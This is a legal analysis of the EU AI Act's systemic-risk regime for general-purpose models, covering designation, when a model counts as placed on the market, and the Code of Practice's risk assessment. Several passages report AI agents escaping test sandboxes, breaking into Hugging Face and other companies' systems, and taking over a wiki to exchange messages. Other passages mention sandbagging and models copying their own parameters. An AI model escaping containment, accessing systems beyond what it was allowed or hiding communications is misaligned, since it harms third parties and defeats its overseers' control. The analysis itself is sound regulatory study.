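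- the training compute, or a combination of indicators such as the cost, duration and energy consumption of training
- the types of input and output, including the state of the art for each type and special cases such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
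- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end-users

The legal scholar Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that it is unclear whether the Commission must apply all the criteria and how it should weigh them. The first half of this seems answerable, since the Annex says that the Commission "shall take into account" the list. On weighting he is right. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls only for an "overall assessment". (Carey also gives a figure of one million for end-users, but the Annex contains no such figure.)

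The weight the Commission gives each criterion could easily decide whether a model is designated. Parameters, data and compute all measure the size of a model or its training, and a distilled model would score low on them. To designate such a model, the Commission would have to give far more weight to what it can do. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act if they prove unsuitable.

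Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model based on impact alone, so a mediocre model with a great many business users could qualify. Its provider would reply that systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model lacks. The Commission says in its guidelines that accepting a rebuttal doesn't prevent it from designating the same model later under Annex XIII. The administrative model above could therefore leave the class because of its limited capabilities and return because half the public offices in Europe use it.

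### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must include the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the provider.

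Oddly, Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. Alerts about classification would seem more relevant, and the legislators intended them to help the AI Office find models that may qualify as systemic-risk models. The omission probably makes little difference in practice, because the Commission can investigate an alert from the panel about classification and then designate the model on its own initiative.

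According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel. If a third of its members authorise it, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model or even open an investigation. But the alert must give reasons, and the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned document from independent experts.

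In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained its full investigative powers in August 2026. The Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

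By early December 2026 there was no public record of any rebuttal, qualified alert or designation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reported that the panel had contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, but mentioned no alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that the Commission's first formal use of its new powers, on 29 August, also consisted of requests for information.

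The leading models are presumably in the class already because of their compute, so the lack of designations isn't very surprising. Article 52 doesn't require anyone to publish a rebuttal or the decision on it, so the Commission could have accepted several without the public knowing.

### Reassessment after six months

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

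If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, for instance, the provider can first request a reassessment on 1 September 2027. If the Commission confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider can make another request from 1 June 2028, and its duties continue throughout.

New reasons could include a large fall in the number of users or the arrival of much more capable models, which would leave the designated model well behind the state of the art. The provider can't simply argue that the Commission misjudged the original evidence, because that reason didn't arise after the designation.

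Article 52(5) doesn't cover models that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold. A flagship model from 2025 may be far from the frontier by 2028, but its provider has no stated right to have the Commission reassess it. The provider could argue, without a set procedure, that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold. Reassessment would probably be more useful to these providers than to those Article 52(5) covers.

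### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

Both routes to classification apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model can fall outside the class even if it is dangerous.

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The versions have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and the smallest is free to download. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act doesn't currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way but should.

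They divide a biological attack into seven steps and think that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including the design of the agent and its weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. They also cite researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The case for regulating ESM3 is therefore open to dispute, but the legal question can be answered separately.

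Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't settle whether a model that can perform a wide range of tasks within biology counts as general-purpose. Recital 98 supports including the biology model ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. Recital 99 weighs against including it, because the examples it gives are text, audio, images and video.

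In their view, the Commission's guidelines then resolve the ambiguity in favour of excluding ESM3. It produces proteins rather than language, images or video, so it fails the Commission's indicative test for general-purpose models. The Commission also gives models of "physical systems" as an out-of-scope example. If ESM3 isn't general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it, however well it meets the criteria in Annex XIII.

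This reading doesn't account for paragraph 20 of the guidelines, where the European Commission allows exceptions to its indicative test in both directions. A model that fails the test is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The language test therefore doesn't exclude ESM3. Nor does the Commission's example of models of physical systems, which it excludes because they can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

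It is unclear whether ESM3's tasks are varied enough, because neither the Act nor the guidelines provide a way to count tasks. The model can generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given structure and annotate a protein's function. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, but a lawyer at the AI Office might well describe them all as protein modelling.

The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII is the best textual argument for including ESM3, because it shows that the legislators had such data in mind. But the argument isn't conclusive, because a broad language model that can also read DNA would fit the wording just as well. The mention therefore makes sense even if a model that works only with proteins can never qualify.

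The paper's compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the 1.4-billion-parameter version, trained on 771 billion tokens, and infer that even the smallest ESM3 is ten times over the 10^23 test. The Commission's shortcut for dense models gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach the published compute figure. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only two or three, so the figure is probably for that version. If so, the small downloadable model, the paper's main concern, may fail the compute half of the indicative test as well as the language half. In that case, the Commission would have to rely entirely on the exception in paragraph 20.

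The Commission could still try designation. Qureshi and colleagues call it the easiest short-term remedy, ideally combined with a revision of the guidelines, which the Commission can make alone. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. This would be the cleanest solution, but it needs new legislation.

A designation would have little effect on ESM3 itself in the short term. The model was already available in 2024, so under the transitional rule its provider would have until August 2027 to comply, and restricting access wouldn't affect copies that people have downloaded. The designation would matter more as a precedent for the next protein model.

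### Is "systemic risk" too uncertain?

More broadly, Carey criticizes the Act for building uncertainty into the law instead of reducing it. In finance, he argues, systemic risk means that one failure can spread through connected institutions, as it did in the 2008 crisis. In the AI Act, the term also covers harm from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democracy, which is far more diffuse and difficult to measure.

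Carey sees the same problem in the tests for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. The standard of high-impact capabilities keeps changing. The compute threshold is precise, but a provider can't learn from it which risks the legislators wanted to prevent. Carey fears that companies will end up deciding this themselves through the Code of Practice, and will prefer risks that are easy to quantify. He doesn't conclude that the models should go unregulated.

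Defenders of the Act reply that the flexibility is deliberate. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary from June 2026, compares a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that can go into civilian or military aircraft. A regulator has to deal with the engine before knowing all its uses, so a fixed list of technologies would soon be out of date. Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, also says the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

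Designation and rebuttal also partly address Carey's criticism that the threshold treats models below it as harmless and equates more compute with more risk. The threshold alone does this, but the Commission can designate a dangerous small model and release a harmless large one from the classification. The uncertainty hardly affects how the biggest developers' models are classified, since these are presumably well above the threshold. It matters for companies close to 10^25 FLOP and for specialised models such as ESM3, whose providers can't tell from the text whether their models are in the class.

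The defence depends on the Commission using its flexibility. Carey expected it to adjust the threshold often because training compute was growing so fast, but there is no sign that it has done so. There is also no designation on record, so providers of unusual models have no decided case to guide them.

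## When a model counts as placed on the market

The Model Report is due by the time a model goes on the EU market, so a signatory has to know which day that is. The date is easy to identify for an ordinary launch, but harder if the company starts with a few selected customers, leaves the EU out of the launch, or uses the model itself for months before selling it. The date also matters because some lawyers think most of the Act doesn't apply to a model until then, though this is disputed.

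### The first supply in the EU

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A free chatbot therefore counts, and so does a release labelled a preview that customers can use for their own work.

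The European Commission gives examples in its guidelines. A model goes on the market when its provider first does one of these things in the EU:

- offers the model through a cloud service or an API, an interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model
- uploads it to a public repository for download, or includes it in a software library
- copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure, or supplies a physical copy
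- launches a web chatbot or a mobile app that contains it

Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own product and launches that product has also placed the model on the market, even if it never sells access to the model itself.

### Models that a company uses only internally

According to recital 97, the duties for models shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. Based on these conditions, the Commission also considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

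An unreleased model that a company uses to summarise its own meetings does not count as placed on the market. If the company uses the model to decide which customers' accounts to close, and some of those customers are in the EU, the Commission would treat it as placed on the market because those decisions affect the customers' rights.

Heavy use for programming is a harder case. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot. The chatbot is a service to third parties, but the company's engineers could write the same code more slowly, so it's debatable whether the model is "essential". Neither the recital nor the guidelines define the word. The company has a stronger argument that the model isn't essential if the chatbot would keep running without it than if the model helps answer each customer's question.

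The Commission's example also has a weak legal basis. Article 3(10) requires a supply, and a company that uses its own model does not supply it to anyone. Recitals help courts interpret an article, but they can't extend it. But recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission could use this to deny these models the exemption for internal use altogether. A provider would answer that "relevant" does not specify which obligations apply.

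If the Commission is right, a signatory could owe a Model Report for a model it has never announced. The AI Office would have trouble noticing the report was missing, since only the signatory would know how it was using the model.

### Whether the Act applies before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, and Article 3(63) similarly leaves such models out of its definition. But the duty to notify can arise before training begins, and the Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including before release. Signatories of the Code make a similar commitment.

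The best argument for a narrow reading is that under Article 3(3) a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. On this reading, neither a general-purpose model nor a provider legally exists before release, and recital 97 confirms that the duties should apply once a model is on the market. Early notification would be an exception that brings no other duties with it. A defender of this reading could also limit early notification to models already on the market that an update will push over the threshold, but recital 112, which refers to planning and allocating compute before training, fits new models much better.

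Supporters of a broader reading can point to recital 114, which calls for evaluating a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A duty to evaluate a model before release can't sensibly begin on release day. The same is true of the duty to protect the model against theft, because a thief can copy an unreleased model. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts experiments from regulation but doesn't remove the duties whose whole purpose is to prepare for a release.

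A middle position fits the text fairly well. A company must have done the required work by the time it releases a model, so it can then be in breach for what it failed to do earlier, but it has no such duty for a model it never releases. The Commission goes further and applies the Article 55 duties as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold.

The dispute matters little to a company that is about to launch a model, since it has to do the work anyway. It matters much more for models that stay inside a company for a long time. One expert quoted by MLex (2026) thinks the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when the public gets access to it. Relatedly, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act tacitly assumes a model has clear boundaries at deployment, which is a poor assumption for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little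 supervision.

### A release to selected customers

Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum number of customers, and the Commission's example of copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure requires only one. Suppose a company gives 20 American firms access on 3 February, adds a bank in Frankfurt on 10 March and opens the model to everyone on 20 April. The model is placed on the EU market on 10 March, so the Model Report is due by then, even though the public launch is six weeks later.

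The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which doesn't treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. Giving a model to an outside laboratory that only looks for dangerous capabilities is much the same. But if the Frankfurt bank uses the model to find weaknesses in its own systems, it is a user, regardless of how the contract describes it.

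In 2026, developers held back models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly because of what they could do in cyberattacks. The US government heavily restricted the distribution of Mythos outside the United States, according to AFP in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA needed months of talks before it could test the model. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that by 23 July, Anthropic had let ENISA analyse the model but was still negotiating with the Commission over the terms for its tests.

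Testing by a public agency is hardly commercial supply, so ENISA's access doesn't show that Mythos was on the EU market, and these reports don't establish whether any European customer had it. If none did, then on the narrow reading Anthropic didn't have to deliver a Model Report for Mythos, even though the EU was very keen to examine the model. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it would use them to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic could have replied that the powers don't cover a model that isn't on the market.

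OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model, which IAPP reported was meant to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. The Commission could examine it without it being placed on the market. But a utility defending its network with the model would be using it in the EU, and supplying it would probably count as placing it on the market, even if OpenAI charged nothing.

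OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, giving it first to a limited set of organisations and promising access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. It isn't documented whether any of those organisations were in the EU. If any were, that first release placed the model on the EU market. Otherwise, it was placed on the market the day the first subscriber or API customer in the EU gained access.

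### A launch that leaves out the EU

A developer that keeps its model out of the EU has not placed it on the market there and does not have to submit a Model Report. But another company's actions may determine when the model is placed on the EU market. Suppose an American developer sells API access only in the United States, where a Polish company's subsidiary builds the model into an accounting program. When the Polish company starts selling the program in Poland, the model is also placed on the EU market.

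Under the guidelines, the American developer is then the provider, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products that other companies intend to sell there. A developer that just doesn't advertise in Europe doesn't meet this standard, and a blocked sign-up page would be open to dispute. An explicit ban in the licence or the terms of service is much safer.

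If the developer has properly excluded the EU, the Polish company becomes the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the company would have to notify the Commission and assess the dangers of a model that it didn't train and can perhaps reach only through an API. Very few companies could do this, so in practice the rule should deter companies from bringing such a model into the EU.

Gardhouse and her co-authors write that the Act also covers general-purpose models whose outputs people use in the EU, but Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems. If an American firm writes a report with an excluded model and a European reads it, that probably doesn't bring the model's developer under Chapter V.

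### A new version of a released model

A model is placed on the market only once, when it is first supplied. If a company releases a model in January and an improved version from the same pre-training run in June, the Commission treats both as one model, so the June release isn't a new placement on the market. A signatory may have to update its existing Model Report, but it doesn't have to produce a first report for a new model. If the June version comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model with its own notification, placement date and report.

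Version numbers don't reliably show whether a release is a new model or an update. A company may train a new base model and call it 5.6 after 5.5, or give an update an entirely new name. Outsiders usually can't tell the difference. Calling a new model an update has limited benefit for the company, because the risk duties for the old model continue and its compute count keeps growing.

It is unclear whether a small model trained to copy a larger one, a technique called distillation, counts as a separate model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins, and says it takes a broad view of what a "model" is. Yet under its rules for counting compute, a provider leaves out the training of the larger model, which makes sense only if the two are separate models. A quantised version, which stores the same parameters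 less precisely to save memory, is much more clearly the same model as the original.

Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market. Under the broad view, if a company is testing an unreleased update to a model it already sells, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market and that the exemption has ended.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to EFE, it ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing high-risk work. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosted data related to the test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that more than 700 agents were involved. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the incident and called it an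 "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026).

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

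Brando Benifei, a European Parliament rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Commission officials, however, told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

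Both accounts could be true, since the Commission may have known without telling Parliament. Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, but gave no details of the exchange. Benifei's broader worry gained some support in November, when Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

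By then the AI Office had moved from talks to formal questions. According to a press report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In early November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

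### Which duties applied to the models under test

Two OpenAI models took part in the attack, and their legal positions differ. The trade association Digital SME Alliance pointed out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, and that OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. If OpenAI had released it before the test began, the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't apply, because it covers only testing before market placement.

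OpenAI said the other model, which was unreleased, was chiefly responsible for the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, because the evaluation was internal and the model wasn't on the market. This conclusion follows naturally from the narrow reading for the unreleased model alone, but it is weaker for the incident as a whole because he doesn't discuss GPT-5.6 Sol. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament read the law the same way and consider this a gap, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

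The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, likewise told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes into the real world.

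The Act doesn't explicitly state such a rule, though the result is attractive. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but market placement requires a supply, and OpenAI didn't supply its model to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. The Commission would do better to argue that breaking into another company isn't a "testing activity", so Article 2(8) no longer applies. Even then, it would have to explain how a company can be the provider of a model it hasn't released.

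Hardwareluxx mentions that the Act might also apply because the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, and an accidental escape from it fits that definition poorly.

The Commission's theory also works better for some duties than for others. A company can start reporting an incident after its model escapes, but a duty to assess the risk of an escape would come too late if it began only then. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people who described the Commission's plans said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They seem to have meant a duty that applied before the escapes, which requires the broad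 reading, at least for the unreleased model.

Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Companies sometimes report incidents while the law is unsettled. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web noted that nobody had explained which obligation the report fell under or when OpenAI had sent it. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents from tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as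 in certified operations.

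## Assessing the risks and deciding whether to release

By the time a model goes on the EU market, a signatory of the Code must have done most of the work that its Model Report describes. It needs an approved Framework, a full assessment of the model's risks, and its own finding that those risks are acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out this work in the first six commitments of its Safety and Security chapter.

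### The Framework

The Framework is a standing document that covers all of a signatory's systemic-risk models. Under Measure 1.1, it describes in general terms how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. It must also contain:

- the trigger points at which the company runs extra, lighter tests on a model, with reasons for choosing them
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers
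- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier
- estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and how
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
- how the company updates the Framework

The company chooses its own trigger points. It might, for instance, test a model every three months or whenever a new group of users gets access. The Code mentions training compute as only one example among several, so *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) incorrectly describes trigger points as compute thresholds that bring new legal obligations.

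The estimates are probably the most useful item for the AI Office. A notification contains little more than a compute figure, but the estimates require a company to forecast when its models will become more dangerous and to state its assumptions. It may give the forecast as a range of dates or as probabilities.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis and a checklist for dividing responsibility. The Code distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can be sure of meeting the requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors the risks doesn't also run research or product development. Otherwise, the same person would be responsible for raising concerns about a model and for getting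 it released.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has released a sample Framework that companies can use as a starting point. It contains example wording and gaps to fill in. METR drew mainly on the Code, but warns that the sample may not fully comply with it.

### Two deadlines for the Framework

A signatory confirms its Framework by obtaining all the approvals its internal rules require. It must do this no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation.

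The provider in the earlier example had to notify by 16 March. If it notified on that day, it would have to confirm the Framework by 13 April and give the AI Office access by about 20 April, before the model had crossed the compute threshold. With a release on 1 September, the other deadline would fall on 18 August and have no effect.

The two-week deadline matters only if a company notifies less than six weeks before release. Suppose it notifies on 1 August, perhaps because it noticed late that its model had crossed the threshold, and wants to release on 1 September. The four-week deadline would give it until 29 August to confirm the Framework, but the two-week deadline requires it to do so by 18 August. The AI Office might then receive the Framework on 25 August, a week before the release.

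After the release, the signatory must review its Framework at least every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has reason to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that staff are following it, for example after a serious incident with a similar model.

### Identifying the risks

The full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. At a minimum, it must complete this process before placing the model on the market, though it can reuse earlier work that still fits the model.

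Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon easier to build for people with little expertise.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
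- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalised deception.

The company must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, and harm to non-human welfare. The company must assess one of these risks further only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

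*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the Code's four specified risks for concentrating on traditional AI safety concerns and almost ignoring fundamental rights, which appear only under manipulation. This is a fair description of the Code's priorities. Fundamental rights feature prominently in the Code's longer list of risks, but a company can decide that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk. It can't do the same for cyber offence, which is one of the four.

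For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber offence scenario, a small criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, then attack hundreds of hospitals at once.

### Analysing the risks

The company then gathers evidence on each risk. Some of it isn't specific to the model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts. The rest comes mostly from model evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The company uses both to work out how a scenario would unfold and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

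The Code requires evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must also try to draw out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. If the relevant attackers would give the model special software tools or train it further, testers must match that. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

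The list of possible risk sources is broad enough to cover AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it includes the ability to learn new tasks and the tendency to collude with other AI systems.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies usually just compare test results with a capability threshold. The article welcomes the Code's requirement that they estimate the actual risk. The requirement is only a modest improvement, since companies can meet it with a qualitative score such as "moderate".

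### Risk tiers and the safety margin

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares it with tiers defined in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the company can add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company considers the next level of danger before the model reaches it. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but it can use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

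When the company interprets its test results, it must include a safety margin to account for the possibility that the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and the safeguards may fail.

Take a company that is assessing cyber offence. All figures here are invented. It measures how many simulated attacks on a company network the model can complete without human help, and its Framework contains four tiers:

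| Tier | Attacks completed | What the company needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Ordinary terms of use |
| 2 | 10% to under 40% | Filters for dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | 40% to under 80% | Tier 2 safeguards, full cyber abilities only for vetted users, stronger protection against theft |
| 4 | 80% or more | No release |

The model completes 33 of 100 attacks, which puts it in Tier 2. But outside testers got six percentage points more out of the company's previous model than its own staff did, and the company expects new tools to add another four points after release. With this margin, the result is 33 + 6 + 4 = 43%, so the company must treat the model as Tier 3. (With 100 attempts, sampling error alone is about nine points in either direction. A cautious company would add a larger margin, though here it would lead to the same tier.)

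The company has prepared only the safeguards for Tier 2, so it can't find the risk acceptable yet. It postpones the release, improves its security and builds a system for vetting users. It also trains the model to refuse cyber requests from unvetted users. Under its Framework, no more than 2% of expert attempts to get around the refusals may succeed. In the first round of testing, 12 of 200 attempts (6%) succeed. The company fixes the weaknesses and tests again. None of the 200 new attempts succeeds, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

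The company repeats the assessment and finds the risk of cyber offence acceptable. The model is still in Tier 3, because the safeguards haven't changed what it can do, but the company now meets the conditions for that tier. Before it can release the model, it must reach the same conclusion about the other risks and about the overall risk.

Anthropic faced a similar decision with Claude Mythos Preview. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic didn't release it publicly and instead gave selected American companies access so they could fix vulnerabilities. Mondaq sees this as the kind of mitigation the Code recommends, and the Code's examples do include limiting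 access to vetted users.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code doesn't specify a maximum level of risk. In the example, the company itself chose 40% as the start of Tier 3, and a competitor could have chosen 60%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' frameworks cover similar risks but use different tiers. Kyrychenko and her co-authors complain more generally that regulators give companies detailed structures for risk assessment but too little guidance on how to carry it out, and they are right at least on tiers. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, and it would be a natural place to compare tiers.

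According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the main benefit is that companies have to set their limits in advance. They may choose the limits themselves, but they can't relax them when a release is approaching and a lot of money depends on it. Before the Code, almost no company had defined such limits.

A company could weaken this protection by updating its Framework. It must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. But the Code doesn't clearly apply the two-week deadline to updates, so a company could raise the limit for a tier a few days before release. It would have to justify the new limit to the AI Office, but the office might not receive the updated Framework until after the launch.

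### Safety and security mitigations

Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which limit what a model does or who can use it. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or expand access in stages. The mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the form of release. For example, a filter on a company's own servers does not protect a model that anyone can download and run elsewhere.

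Commitment 6 covers preventing theft and unauthorised access. The company defines a Security Goal, stating which attackers it aims to stop. These must include at least insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code lists measures such as encryption, background checks and strict limits on who can reach the model's parameters. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

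The Code counts AI models among the possible insiders because a model might copy its own parameters to another computer or sabotage the company's work. It recommends running models in closed environments called sandboxes. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox before the Hugging Face break-in.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Stealing it would then give an attacker little that isn't already available.

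### Measure 4.2: the decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may only proceed with developing the model, making it available on the market or using it if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

The signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable, and neither the AI Office nor an outside evaluator has to agree. It must describe in its Framework whether outsiders have any influence on the decision, but it can state that they have none. A signatory that honestly finds the risks acceptable and turns out to be wrong has still followed this rule. However, it could have breached other commitments if it relied on poor tests or an inadequate safety margin.

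If the company doesn't find the risks acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. In particular, it must:

- keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
- add safety or security mitigations
- identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new determination

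The measure therefore resembles a release gate that the company operates itself. It also applies to models that a company uses only internally, although a full assessment is required only before a model is placed on the market and when certain later changes occur. During development, the company can rely on lighter tests unless the results show that more testing is needed. These lighter tests may not be enough. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing them.

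### Independent external evaluators

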